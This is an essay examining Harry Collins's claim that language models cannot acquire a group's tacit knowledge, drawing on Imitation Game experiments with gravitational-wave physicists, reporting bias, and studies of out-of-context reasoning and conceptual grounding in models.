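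A small circle is not enough to give a child a sense of what is proper. The children of conspiracy theorists may grow up in a family as close and consistent as any other. Collins says that such families generally remain outliers because other families and the wider society do not reinforce their views. If so, contact with more people protects the child. His argument seems to depend on early socialization in a small group and later correction by a wider one, but he says much more about the early stage.

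It is hard to find out whether people could manage without the narrow start, since all normal children have it. Collins mentions children who did not receive normal care, but they lacked love as well as stable descriptions of things. He also mentions the apes Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, whom researchers tried to teach humanlike language. Neither made much progress, and he thinks this was almost certainly because they had the wrong kind of brain and vocal anatomy. If the same upbringing has such different results in different learners, a very different learner might get a similar result from a different upbringing.

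Collins himself recounts a similar case in chess. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster, because grandmasters see the board as a whole while a computer can only work through possible moves, whose number grows very quickly. In fact, to beat a grandmaster, a computer had to look only a little further ahead than the machines Dreyfus knew. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but computers could win another way. Collins could likewise be right that people acquire collective tacit knowledge through socialization in childhood but wrong that machines must acquire it that way.

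Collins said in 2021 that a machine with human-like intelligence must be able to absorb every culture, "including the crazy ones", but in 2024 he complained that models absorb all of them. These views are consistent if he means that a machine, like a baby, should be able to learn any culture but should grow up in one. On that reading, the training corpus is too broad, and a developer could try to fix this by choosing the training texts and their order.

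### The books Collins did not write

Collins's main evidence that models lack a sense of truth is that they make things up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it gave a convincing answer that listed six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He says this would suggest a psychopath if a human did it, but the model is worse because it does not know what truth is.

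The model's list of Collins's books is a real failure, but not the kind we would expect from his argument. If models failed because they mix text from mainstream groups with text from outlying ones, they should go wrong mostly on subjects those groups dispute, and no group disputes which books Collins wrote. Messy records might explain why the list includes other people's books, but they cannot explain why it includes a book that nobody wrote.

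Pretraining suggests a more ordinary explanation than a lack of socialization for why a model invents book titles. After "His books include", a title that sounds like sociology fits. If the real titles appear often in the corpus, they will be the most probable continuation, but if they don't, an invented one may fit just as well. A socialized person would also invent a few titles if an examiner demanded six and did not accept blanks. A lack of socialization might explain why the model shows no embarrassment, but it does not explain why the model invents a book title yet gets the capital of France right.

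Collins and Thorne later gave an account that fits the facts better. Models are unreliable on subjects where writing is unsettled, because the statistics are haphazard. They give sound answers where writers nearly agree, but make mistakes again where one standard answer dominates completely, because a model may give that answer even when someone has changed the question. This account attributes errors to the state of the written record, and it would explain them just as well if primary socialization had nothing to do with truth.

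An anonymous referee, whom Collins calls α, said that the 2024 paper was out of date before it appeared, partly because α had tried a later version of ChatGPT and it did not invent any publications. Collins replies in the second part of the paper that α may have asked a different question or been lucky, and that ChatGPT might have invented publications again after a few more tries. He also suggests that developers could have added a module that checks titles against a list of real books, which would leave the tendency to fabricate unchanged everywhere else. He cites a *Financial Times* article from April 2024 as a sign that the problem remained.

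Collins says that if developers really had cured fabrication, he would be fascinated and want to know how. He thinks the paper would still have been useful in that case because it directed attention to the right place, as Dreyfus's mistake about chess did. He sees outside critics as a "red team" whose job is to say that a machine will never do one thing without another, so that everyone learns something when the critics turn out to be wrong. He admits that he is not up to date with the technology and wishes he understood the transformer, the design on which these models are based.

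Much of this is fair. One good answer is weak evidence that a problem has gone away, and it does not show how the machine produced it. But failures have the same limits, and Collins took one bad list of books as a sign of missing socialization without knowing what had produced it. If α has to identify the mechanism behind a good answer before it can count against the theory, Collins should have to do the same for a bad answer before it counts in the theory's favour.

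Neither of these chats measured how often models fabricate. Comparing older and newer models would require putting the same questions to both many times, with and without web search. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which is close to the checking module that Collins imagined. If newer models invent fewer titles only when they can search, that would not weaken his argument. A large drop without search would be harder for him to explain, because those models were not socialized in childhood either, though he could still credit the corrections that developers make after pretraining, which he calls "retrospective socialisation".

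### Bringing up a machine

Collins argues that a model that has only read the internet will lack a sense of what is true and proper, but he allows that a machine brought up among people might acquire one. He says that a machine with a human-like moral compass would have to grow up in a regular family, much as researchers once tried to raise apes among people. It would need to understand speech and to recognize objects at least as well as a child with a physical disability does. He thinks future technology could do both. He admits that even this upbringing might not work, but finds it "hard to see how any other approach could work".

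Collins and Thorne imagine a similar experiment with specialists, in which a model picks up physics by listening to physicists talk. They think it would still lack the general training that physicists get before they specialize, because this kind of learning needs "a structured exposure not a haphazard exposure". They also point out that researchers could run socialization experiments on machines that would be unethical to run on children.

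Researchers could test whether a machine needs a restricted beginning by training two models of the same design on the same text in different orders. The first would start with a small body of writing in which everyone agrees about ordinary things, and would read the quarrels and conspiracy theories later. The second would read everything mixed together. If the second were just as good at telling true statements from false ones, it would be hard to maintain that a machine needs a restricted beginning. If it were clearly worse, Collins would have his first direct evidence that the order matters, but not that the beginning has to involve trust, parents or speech.

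## Whether language alone can carry a group's know-how

Part of Collins's own theory seems to favour language models. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, defines interactional expertise as the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People can acquire it, and come to understand a specialist group's work, by talking with the group's members, without ever doing the work themselves. Contributory expertise, by contrast, is the ability to do the group's work and add to it. If people can learn this much from talk, a machine trained on what people say and write might also learn a good deal.

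### An outsider among physicists

Collins got the term from his fieldwork. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he went to nearly every conference and workshop on gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that physicists detect with lasers. He could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus, but he found he could take part competently in technical conversation over lunch.

In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) give the example of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project whose detectors have four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to roughly the level the big detectors needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light that the big detectors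 would depend on. It had not, and Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could introduce new noise. Barish said "Of course", though he expected only tedious technical problems. Collins had taken his general line from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he had to work out for himself which question would answer Barish's point.

Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, argues that this kind of expertise must be common, because specialists coordinate their work without being able to do each other's jobs. Each specialist in gravitational waves does perhaps one or two of the field's practical tasks and understands the others through conversation. On this view, Collins differed from any one of them by a single practical skill. This view understates the difference, because the specialists had all trained as physicists first. Collins and Thorne later acknowledged that Collins had missed this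 training.

Collins sums up his position as "language contains practice", by which he means three things. First, a group's language develops alongside its work and comes to include what the members understand about it. Second, someone fluent in that language can make practical judgments as good as a practitioner's, although talking about a physical skill such as riding a bicycle doesn't teach anyone to do it. Third, learners pick up much of this understanding from how words and silences go together, without anyone spelling it out. The third claim matters most for language models, because pretraining also relies on the relations between words.

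### Imitation Games with people

In 2004 Collins and his colleagues at Cardiff began to test the idea with colour-blind people. Judges with normal colour vision each questioned two hidden people, one who also had normal colour vision and one who was colour-blind but pretended not to be. The judges could not tell which was which. The team's explanation was that colour-blind people have been immersed in other people's talk about colour all their lives (quoted in Mind Hacks, *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, 2008).

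The contrasting case was perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Few people have it, so the rest have heard little talk from those who do. Judges with perfect pitch could pick out people who were only pretending to have it. The team's report, *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), concludes that people can pass as full members of a group in such tests if they are well socialized in its language, but not otherwise. The result seems to depend on how much of the group's talk someone has heard.

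Collins and Evans later proposed that in any test of language alone, a person with only interactional expertise can in principle match a contributory expert. They did not really believe this, and in 2007 they tested people who had been blind from a very early age to find where it failed. Sighted judges asked questions such as how far over the line a tennis ball has to land before the umpire can be sure it is out. To the researchers' surprise, the judges found it very hard to identify the blind participants. Sighted people who pretended to be blind were much easier to identify, presumably because they spend little time in blind people's conversation.

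People may still not mention what everyone can see. People looking at a banana, for example, rarely tell each other that it is yellow. In experiments that The Psychologist describes, blind people agreed less than sighted people about which colour goes with which object, though they reasoned in much the same way about why things have the colours they do.

In the test closest to the question about expert groups, Collins himself was the pretender. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was his. Seven could not tell which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist. Jim Giles reported this in *Nature* in 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools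 physics judges". Collins objects that the test demonstrated real understanding and was not a hoax.

The rules helped Collins by banning mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organizers edited out obvious signs of style. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, the reviewer objects to the ban on mathematics. The two sociologists had defended it by saying that many physicists do not need mathematics at all, so the reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work. The test therefore shows that Collins could discuss the physics in words, which is less than a physicist can do. The questions may also have been too easy to separate anyone, which could explain why seven judges were undecided.

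A second test in 2015 addressed that last concern. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself each answered eight new questions. Markers scored the 72 answers in random order from 1 to 4, so each participant's total could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
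|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to themselves and well above the astronomers, so the questions separated people. The groups were very small, but the gap was wide. The astronomer who did best had learned about the field from seminars, papers from committee work, and popular articles. Physics training and some reading had not made up for years of conversation. The Physics World reviewer would still prefer a physicist from another field to someone like Collins to referee a technical paper. This test does not show that he is wrong, because refereeing involves checking work as well as discussing it.

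Collins had been to only about one meeting a year for some time, and one of his mistakes shows that his knowledge was out of date. He thought the main reason to build a detector underground was to escape small changes in gravity caused by moving air, and he marked the physicists down for disagreeing. But over the previous decade they had decided that this effect was small and that ripples in the ground mattered more. Collins concludes that interactional expertise fades without constant contact. Yet his evidence that opinion had changed is two articles, from 2000 and 2011, which anyone could have read. A person who kept up with the literature but spoke to nobody might have got this question right.

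### Whether the learner needs a body

The idea of interactional expertise grew partly out of an argument about computers. In 1967 Hubert Dreyfus claimed that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied by citing the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but had become fluent through conversation with her carers.

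Collins agrees with Lenat that Madeleine's case counts against Dreyfus. He explains her case by accepting the social embodiment thesis, that a group's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have, but rejecting the individual embodiment thesis, that each speaker must have such a body to learn the language. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it, and Collins agrees that a society of talking lions would have no word for our kind of chair, because lions' knees do not bend the right way for sitting on one. But he thinks a lion cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as they do.

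Philosophers objected that Collins had underestimated how much of a body Madeleine had. *On interactional expertise* (Selinger and Mix, 2004) accused him of misunderstanding embodiment. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger argued that the body is important in first learning a language, and challenged Collins to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language. Madeleine was not such a case, since she had a front and a back and could feel which way was down. Collins conceded that his evidence showed less than he had thought, but said that Selinger's argument required only a vestigial body. Dreyfus maintained that full understanding requires bodily engagement. Collins thinks this would commit Dreyfus to saying that nobody can coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

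By 2020 Collins had weakened his position further and no longer thought Madeleine's case showed that a computer could do without a body. She had a human brain, which evolved together with human bodies and speech, and computers do not inherit one. He thinks cats and dogs raised in human homes never learn to talk because, like the apes Washoe and Nim, they have the wrong kind of brain. But he added that if engineers could build a machine with a human brain's capacity to learn, immersion in talk might be enough to socialize it. He left open whether it would also need some senses.

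Language models now meet Selinger's challenge, at least if it concerns only performance, because they became fluent without limbs, and some learned from text alone. This is consistent with the social embodiment thesis, since the people who wrote the text had bodies. A test that consists only of conversation cannot settle whether the models also meet Dreyfus's demand for full understanding.

### From talk to text

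People can acquire a group's understanding from its talk, and they get much of it from how members use words rather than from explicit statements. Writing preserves a good deal of this usage, and pretraining fits a model to it. So if a learner does not need a body like everyone else's, a model might acquire the same understanding from text.

The argument is weakest where it moves from talk to writing. For Collins, speaking is itself a practice, and people become fluent by doing it among fluent speakers. When he tried an argument on Barish, Barish answered that argument. During pretraining, nobody answers what the model produces, and the only replies it is trained on are replies to other people.

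The experiments with people cannot show how much this matters. Those who passed had spent years in conversation, and those who failed had neither heard much of the relevant talk nor read very deeply. The experiments would need to include someone who had read everything a field has published but never met any of its members. No person could do that, but a language model comes fairly close. Collins's laser study does not fill the gap. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, but building a laser takes contributory expertise, which he does not claim people can get from talk alone either.

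### Speech that nobody writes down

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide what to take seriously largely by talking in closed groups, which models cannot join. The physicist Joe Weber had claimed for decades to have detected gravitational waves, and in 1996 he published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists in the field about the paper, he found that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had fallen so low that they did not think it worth looking at. In 2015 the screening program of the main physics preprint server still passed the paper, because nothing in the text looked wrong.

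Anyone can read about this now because Collins wrote it down. Some of what groups say among themselves eventually reaches print, so a model's disadvantage should be greatest with recent judgments and with groups that no sociologist has studied.

Email is already text, but Collins and Thorne treat it as a continuation of conversation only between people who have got to know each other face to face. Collins found out why this matters in September 2015, when LIGO picked up the signal that became the first confirmed detection. He saved 104 emails from the first two days, sent by 45 people, of whom he roughly knew only 20. He could read the arguments but often could not tell how seriously to take them. When he told one physicist that he found a certain argument very weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know that person,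 so he could not tell what to make of the remark.

A complete transcript of those two days would therefore have left a newcomer puzzled. Twenty years of the same group's emails might not, because the newcomer could see whose warnings had turned out to be right and whose messages nobody answered. Collins got to know the physicists by meeting them, but that does not mean it is the only way. In practice, few groups publish their archives. Enron's emails are a famous exception, made public only because the company collapsed and regulators investigated it.

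Public forums, podcasts and recorded lectures hold plenty of informal talk, including the gossip and complaints that journals leave out, but the people taking part know that strangers can read or hear it. Training on audio as well as transcripts would add tone of voice and hesitation, and so recover some of the silences that Collins mentions. The training data would still lack what people said in meetings that nobody recorded.

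More public text can even make matters worse. Collins gives the example of war, which soldiers are reluctant to discuss with people who have not been at the front. Much of the talk that reaches civilians is jingoistic, so someone who learned about war from it would be misled as well as ignorant. Criminal gangs and the very rich also keep outsiders away from their conversation, but groups do admit outsiders who are useful to them. Collins cites W. E. B. Du Bois on black servants in America, who came to know their white employers' world because they worked in it, while the employers had no need to learn about theirs. A company that has software take notes in its meetings likewise lets the software in because it is useful, though whether any model learns from the notes depends on what the company allows.

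Collins and Thorne accept that access to speech could give models more of a group's tacit knowledge, but they think giving models that access would be dangerous. Scientists control what enters their discussions by controlling who may take part. A model that continually took in speech from everywhere would have no such boundary, and its developers could not correct so much new material afterwards. This is a good objection to collecting speech in bulk, but it is weaker against a model given only speech from LIGO's meetings, since LIGO has already decided who may speak there. A more likely problem in that case is that physicists would stop saying what they think of each other once a machine was recording them.

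### Why an ordinary Turing test is too easy

Models have done well at passing for people in general. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had students and paid online volunteers hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a humanlike persona, more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, they picked it 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

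This is decent evidence of general social fluency, since a program must be able to keep up a persona to benefit from it. But judges can catch only the mistakes they recognize. In the 2015 test, the social scientists with no connection to Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20 marks, while the specialists' marks ranged from 17 to 27. If such non-specialists questioned a model about gravitational waves, its success would show very little, so Collins wants members of the group to ask the questions.

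Collins also points out that Turing's original proposal was closer to an Imitation Game than most modern versions. As he reads it, Turing wanted to compare a computer pretending to be a woman with a man pretending to be a woman. The equivalent here would compare a model posing as a gravitational-wave physicist with an astronomer from the same department posing as one. A model that did no better than the astronomer would have shown some knowledge of physics but little of the specialists' own understanding.

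The rules would have to change for a machine. Banning mathematics helped Collins because he was weak at it, but many current models are good at it and would lose an advantage. Editing out style would hide some of the most obvious signs that a machine had written the answers. The judges might also identify a model by something unrelated to gravitational waves, such as its unusually broad knowledge of other subjects. Marking anonymous answers for understanding, as in 2015, avoids that problem but no longer tests whether the model could pass as a colleague.

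The most useful questions would be about what the physicists had discussed but not published, such as whose result they privately doubted. If a model failed these questions but did well on the rest, the experimenters could give it the group's emails and meeting transcripts and ask about new cases. Improvement to the level of a member would suggest that the model had failed because it lacked access to those discussions. If it still could not tell whom to believe, Collins would have better evidence than he has now that a learner has to take part in the conversation.

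## How unstated knowledge can be recovered from text

A group's unstated standards affect what its members do, and some of what they do gets written down. In an office that cares about punctuality, someone who arrives ten minutes late to a meeting will probably apologize, and a colleague who describes the meeting may mention the apology. Pretraining penalizes bad predictions, so it pushes a model's parameters towards capturing whatever makes that office's accounts differ from those of a more relaxed one, even if no writer states it.

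Readers can recover an unstated norm from text only if the text would be different without the norm. If strict and relaxed offices produced the same documents equally often, no reader could tell the offices apart by their documents. Readers could not at first have learned about the short top lead of the early TEA lasers this way, because it left no trace in what the builders wrote.

### Twenty accounts of meetings

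Suppose someone reads twenty accounts of meetings at one company, and none of them states a norm of punctuality. If the norm there is strict, each account has a probability of 0.3 of mentioning an apology for lateness. If it is lax, the probability is 0.1. Six of the accounts mention an apology and fourteen do not. To see which norm they favour, the reader divides the probability of this result under a strict norm by its probability under a lax one. This gives the likelihood ratio:

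(0.3/0.1)⁶ × (0.7/0.9)¹⁴ ≈ 729 × 0.0296 ≈ 22

The accounts are about 22 times as likely under the strict norm as under the lax one. A reader who first thought both norms equally likely should now be about 96 percent sure that the company is strict. Each account that mentions an apology triples the ratio, and each one that doesn't cuts it by a little over a fifth. If only two accounts had mentioned an apology, the full set would have been about 10 times as likely under the lax norm.

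If the probability of an apology were 0.1 under both norms, every factor in the calculation would be 1, so the ratio would stay at 1 no matter how many accounts the reader read.

A model in pretraining does not calculate this ratio, but its penalty is closely related to it. If, for simplicity, the presence of an apology is treated as a single prediction, a model that gave apologies a probability of 0.3 would get a total penalty over the twenty accounts about 3.07 lower than a model that gave them 0.1. This difference is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the probability with the lower penalty here is also the one the evidence supports.

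The example unrealistically assumes that the reader knows in advance how often strict and lax companies produce apologies. A model has to learn this from other text, perhaps from companies where people complain openly about latecomers. It is not obvious even that strict companies produce more apologies, since they have fewer late arrivals to apologize for. The calculation also assumes that the accounts are independent. If one secretary who apologizes habitually wrote all twenty, they would be much weaker evidence.

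Something other than a norm might also produce the same apologies. If the local trains are terrible, people may often arrive late and apologize even where nobody much minds. A model that had learned about the bad trains would predict these twenty accounts as well as one that had learned the norm. Other kinds of text could distinguish the two explanations, such as an account of someone apologizing for being late from the next room, which bad trains don't explain. So a norm can be recovered from text only if it affects the text in a way that nothing else would.

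There is some reason to expect groups to leave traces in the texts they produce. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are models of varieties of language. In linguistics, a variety is a population of texts defined by who produces them, in what setting and when. Grieve and colleagues expect any group or setting that a society recognizes to develop its own patterns of language over time, if only because people favour words for the things that matter to them.

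This argument is more convincing for groups than for individual norms. A model might recognize an engineer's prose from its vocabulary without learning when engineers forgive a late arrival. Grieve and colleagues also count conversations as texts, so a training corpus is only a sample of any variety of language, and often a poor one.

### What people leave out

People tend not to write down what everyone takes for granted. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call the resulting mismatch between the world and its description in text reporting bias. They discuss programs that gather general knowledge by counting how often statements appear, and they check some counts in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared more than four times as often as "hugged". Plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes,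 although by their figures a motorcycle is about 650 times as likely to crash per mile. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, so a program that used these counts to estimate how often people are late would get an answer of nearly always.

Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly with a maxim from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers should give as much information as needed and no more. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. People also write about what interests them, which is why texts mention murder so often.

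This bias is less damaging for norms than it seems, because people write about lateness when it breaks a norm. Norms that nobody breaks are harder to recover, because there are no breaches to report and people don't report keeping them. Meeting minutes, for example, don't record that everyone stayed dressed. Gordon and Van Durme think people hardly ever state some basic knowledge, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

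A sentence can imply things the speaker takes for granted, as when "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two. Unstated knowledge can also show up when an expectation fails, as when "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses often break. The same should work for norms. If a new employee writes "I came in twenty minutes late and nobody even looked up", the word "even" shows that she expected people to react, probably because they did at her last job.

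In 2013 a programmer had to decide which constructions to look for. Pretraining does not require this, because a model predicts what follows "but" and "even" better if its parameters reflect what people usually expect. The bias remains, however, because a model that learns to continue text as people write it also learns to mention lateness far more often than punctuality. How often it mentions something is therefore a poor guide to how common that thing is.

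### When silence is evidence

If people leave out what is redundant, a reader who understands this can learn from the omissions. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a version of this idea for entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. The paper responds to critics who had argued that training on text alone could not teach a model what sentences mean.

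The argument starts with an unrealistic speaker who picks sentences at random from those the speaker believes true. After saying x, this speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x if x entails y, since y is then certain to be true as well. If x does not entail y, there are situations where x is true and y is false. In those the speaker could repeat x but not say y, so y is less likely than a repeat of x. If p(x, y) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, then x entails y exactly when p(x, y) = p(x, x). This test uses only the probabilities of texts, so it doesn't require checking whether x or y is true.

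Their more realistic speaker weighs what a sentence would tell the listener against the effort of saying it. If x already entails y, then adding y tells the listener nothing, and only the effort counts. The same is true of saying y twice. In both cases the speaker should be equally reluctant to add y rather than stop, which gives a different test:

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end)

Here "end" means that the text stops after the first sentence. The test uses only the probabilities of texts, which a language model estimates.

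The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model must have learned the probabilities perfectly. Writers must be trying to inform someone who has absorbed everything already said, and they must gain nothing from repeating it. But real writers repeat themselves to explain, summarize, or emphasize a point. Estimating the probabilities by counting would also take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on, and that testing ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of 2022 did this well enough for rare text.

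The proof also does not cover social norms. In the proof, a sentence is redundant only if earlier sentences in the same text imply it, but people at a company leave out the punctuality norm because they all know it before anyone starts writing.

In the worked example, the fourteen accounts with no apology counted as evidence only because strict and lax companies leave apologies out at different rates. This suggests that a norm nobody mentions might still be learnable if people who lacked it would have mentioned something else. For example, writers from a place where meetings start whenever enough people turn up might say how long they waited. If writers everywhere were equally silent, their silence would not help to identify the norm.

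### Inferring facts that no document states

Models can piece together an unstated fact from scattered evidence, at least when researchers arrange the evidence for them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that is, trained the finished models further on a small, specialized dataset. In one task, they gave Paris and four other cities meaningless names such as "City 50337". The training examples gave only the distance or direction between a renamed city and cities identified by their real names, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures.

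None of the examples gave a disguised city's real name. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to name a disguised city without reasoning in writing first, it was right 56 percent of the time. They also asked what people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, and it gave the right food an average probability of 57 percent.

They ran four other tasks on the same plan.

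| What the model trained on | What it had to work out | How GPT-3.5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips of a coin | Whether the coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time | Low accuracy, but the probabilities it gave identified the coin for 22 of 24 trained models |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | What each function does | Right on most simple functions, poor on more complex ones |
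| Inputs and outputs of two functions with no names | Which two functions they were | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80 percent on average |

The coins and the hidden values most resemble an unstated norm, because a reader learns almost nothing from one example. Distinguishing the two coins with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. If the sum of three hidden values is odd, any one of them could still be 0 or 1.

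Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them. The model essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden values. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the answers during training, rather than remembering examples and combining them when asked. The comparison was uneven, though, because training used thousands of examples for each city and the researchers made no effort to find good prompts.

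Collective tacit knowledge would be harder to recover in at least one respect. GPT-3.5 already had a great deal of information about Paris and only needed to connect a new name to it. A norm that members of a group cannot put into words may not be described anywhere, which would leave a model nothing to connect it to. The task with two unnamed functions comes closest to this, because nothing in the examples indicated that there were two functions to find, and it was one of the tasks on which the model did badly.

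The training sets were also much tidier than a web corpus. Treutlein and colleagues say pretraining could be harder because so many documents are irrelevant, or easier because the relevant ones are more varied. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. Both are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models cannot do.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) extended these results by examining where a model stores what it learns. The researchers added new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained only the representations of those symbols. Symbols related by size ended up arranged somewhat like numbers, and symbols described as equal in the training text ended up closer together. This is modest evidence for the structural reading, since the representations reflected how the symbols were related.

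Collins complains that mainstream and outlying views look the same online. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews relevant experiments by Berglund and colleagues and by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who trained models on claims from several sources, along with outcomes that confirmed some sources and contradicted others. The models absorbed more from the sources that the outcomes had confirmed. A model can therefore learn something about which sources are reliable without anyone labelling them. But the outcomes have to be in the training text, so this doesn't help with a case like Joe Weber's 1996 paper, which other physicists ignored.

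The same review mentions work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe behaviour they had learned. If a model can sometimes state what its training examples only implied, as this work and the disguised cities suggest, it might also be able to state part of what a group knows but has never said. The careful version of Collins's claim is compatible with this.

### Concepts that depend on the body

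If text preserves some kinds of knowledge better than others, models trained on it should have characteristic gaps. Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for these gaps by comparing models' ratings of words with people's. An earlier version of the study is *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023). The human ratings came from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, two large collections of standard ratings. People had rated words for qualities such as how much emotion they carry and how far they involve touch, taste or movement.

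The models came close to people on emotion, salience, and how easily a word brings an image to mind, but did noticeably worse on the senses and movement. The researchers concluded that a model trained on language alone acquires an impoverished version of sensorimotor knowledge. They also tested models trained on both images and text, and suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough for humanlike concepts, although the match with people did not simply improve with each added kind of input.

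Text still carries a surprising amount of information about the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites Abdou and colleagues, who found that models trained only on text recover part of the structure of human colour perception. That finding fits the experiments in which blind people reasoned about colours much as sighted people did.

If the gap were confined to the body, text would lose somatic tacit knowledge but keep collective tacit knowledge. The ratings give this division some support, because emotional associations are closer than the feel of a surface to what a person needs to know at a funeral. Writers also have a reason to mention disapproval, but they seldom have one to mention which muscles they used.

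But the studies do not test either kind of knowledge directly. Someone who rates "kick" as involving the leg has stated a fact about kicking, but Collins uses "somatic tacit knowledge" to refer to abilities, such as being able to kick. Likewise, a model could rate "funeral" as a sad word without being able to judge when a joke at a funeral would be well received.

*The Grounding Gap* also makes the division look less clear-cut. It repeats, with 21 models, two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts. For abstract nouns, people mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models differed from people by a large and consistent margin in how they grounded these concepts. Because people draw partly on social life to understand abstract words, the models' lack of taste and touch cannot fully explain the gap.

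The researchers then found that Google's Gemma models have some internal features related to sensation, inner states and social concepts. Part of the gap may therefore come from which properties a model lists when asked, rather than from what it represents. Post-training could plausibly cause this by rewarding dictionary-like answers, although nobody seems to have shown that it does.

### What the model then holds

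Suppose a model has learned from thousands of accounts when a latecomer owes an apology, even though none of the accounts states this. People give quite different descriptions of what the model has acquired.

A neural network can sort badly handwritten numerals into the right ten classes without anyone labelling them, and researchers often call this unsupervised learning. Collins disagrees, since there are ten classes only because people invented ten numerals, so the network has found a pattern that people put there. He calls this implicit supervision and reserves "no supervision" for objects found in nature. On this account, the people who apologized to one another at the meetings were implicitly supervising the model.

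This seems right about where the knowledge comes from. It is also a substantial concession, since it explains how a model could pick up a group's standards without joining the group. But it doesn't distinguish models from people. A child who learns to recognize a 7 is also finding a pattern that other people put there, and we still regard the knowledge as the child's own.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a corpus already contains the products of people's sensory and social experience, and that a model "exploits this grounding without possessing it". If so, a model should succeed only on subjects where the corpus has enough consistent, accurate and well-spread examples. This prediction is sensible, but it is hard to say beforehand how many examples are enough, given that GPT-3.5 could name a disguised city that no example had named. Whether a model possesses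 what it has learned also depends on what acquisition means. It plainly doesn't on the membership reading, but on the structural reading it seems to possess a fact that it worked out during training and can use in new questions.

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the slides for a talk in March, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI uses formulas to retrieve and combine what people have written. By formulas he means templates, tropes, genres and conventions. Much of human culture, from oral epics to scientific papers, consists of these formulas, which pass from person to person as traditions. He therefore calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". In his view, someone who has a chatbot write a job application is dealing indirectly with the people who wrote thousands of earlier applications.

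In a 2025 blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, he says that people normally learn formulas by immersing themselves in a tradition and practicing it, and that even those deep inside the tradition do not consciously articulate many of its formulas. He adds that large models have learned nearly all of these formulas. If so, models have acquired much of what groups know but have not said, without belonging to one.

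Shalizi's post explains how this could happen. A model smooths its estimates of what comes next by treating contexts that look different as similar when the difference has not affected what comes next. This lets it respond sensibly to a prompt that nobody has written before. It also learns which distinctions to ignore, which is much of what a newcomer to a group has to learn. But Shalizi infers "nearly all" from how developers fit these models and does not measure it, and some formulas may never be written down because of reporting bias.

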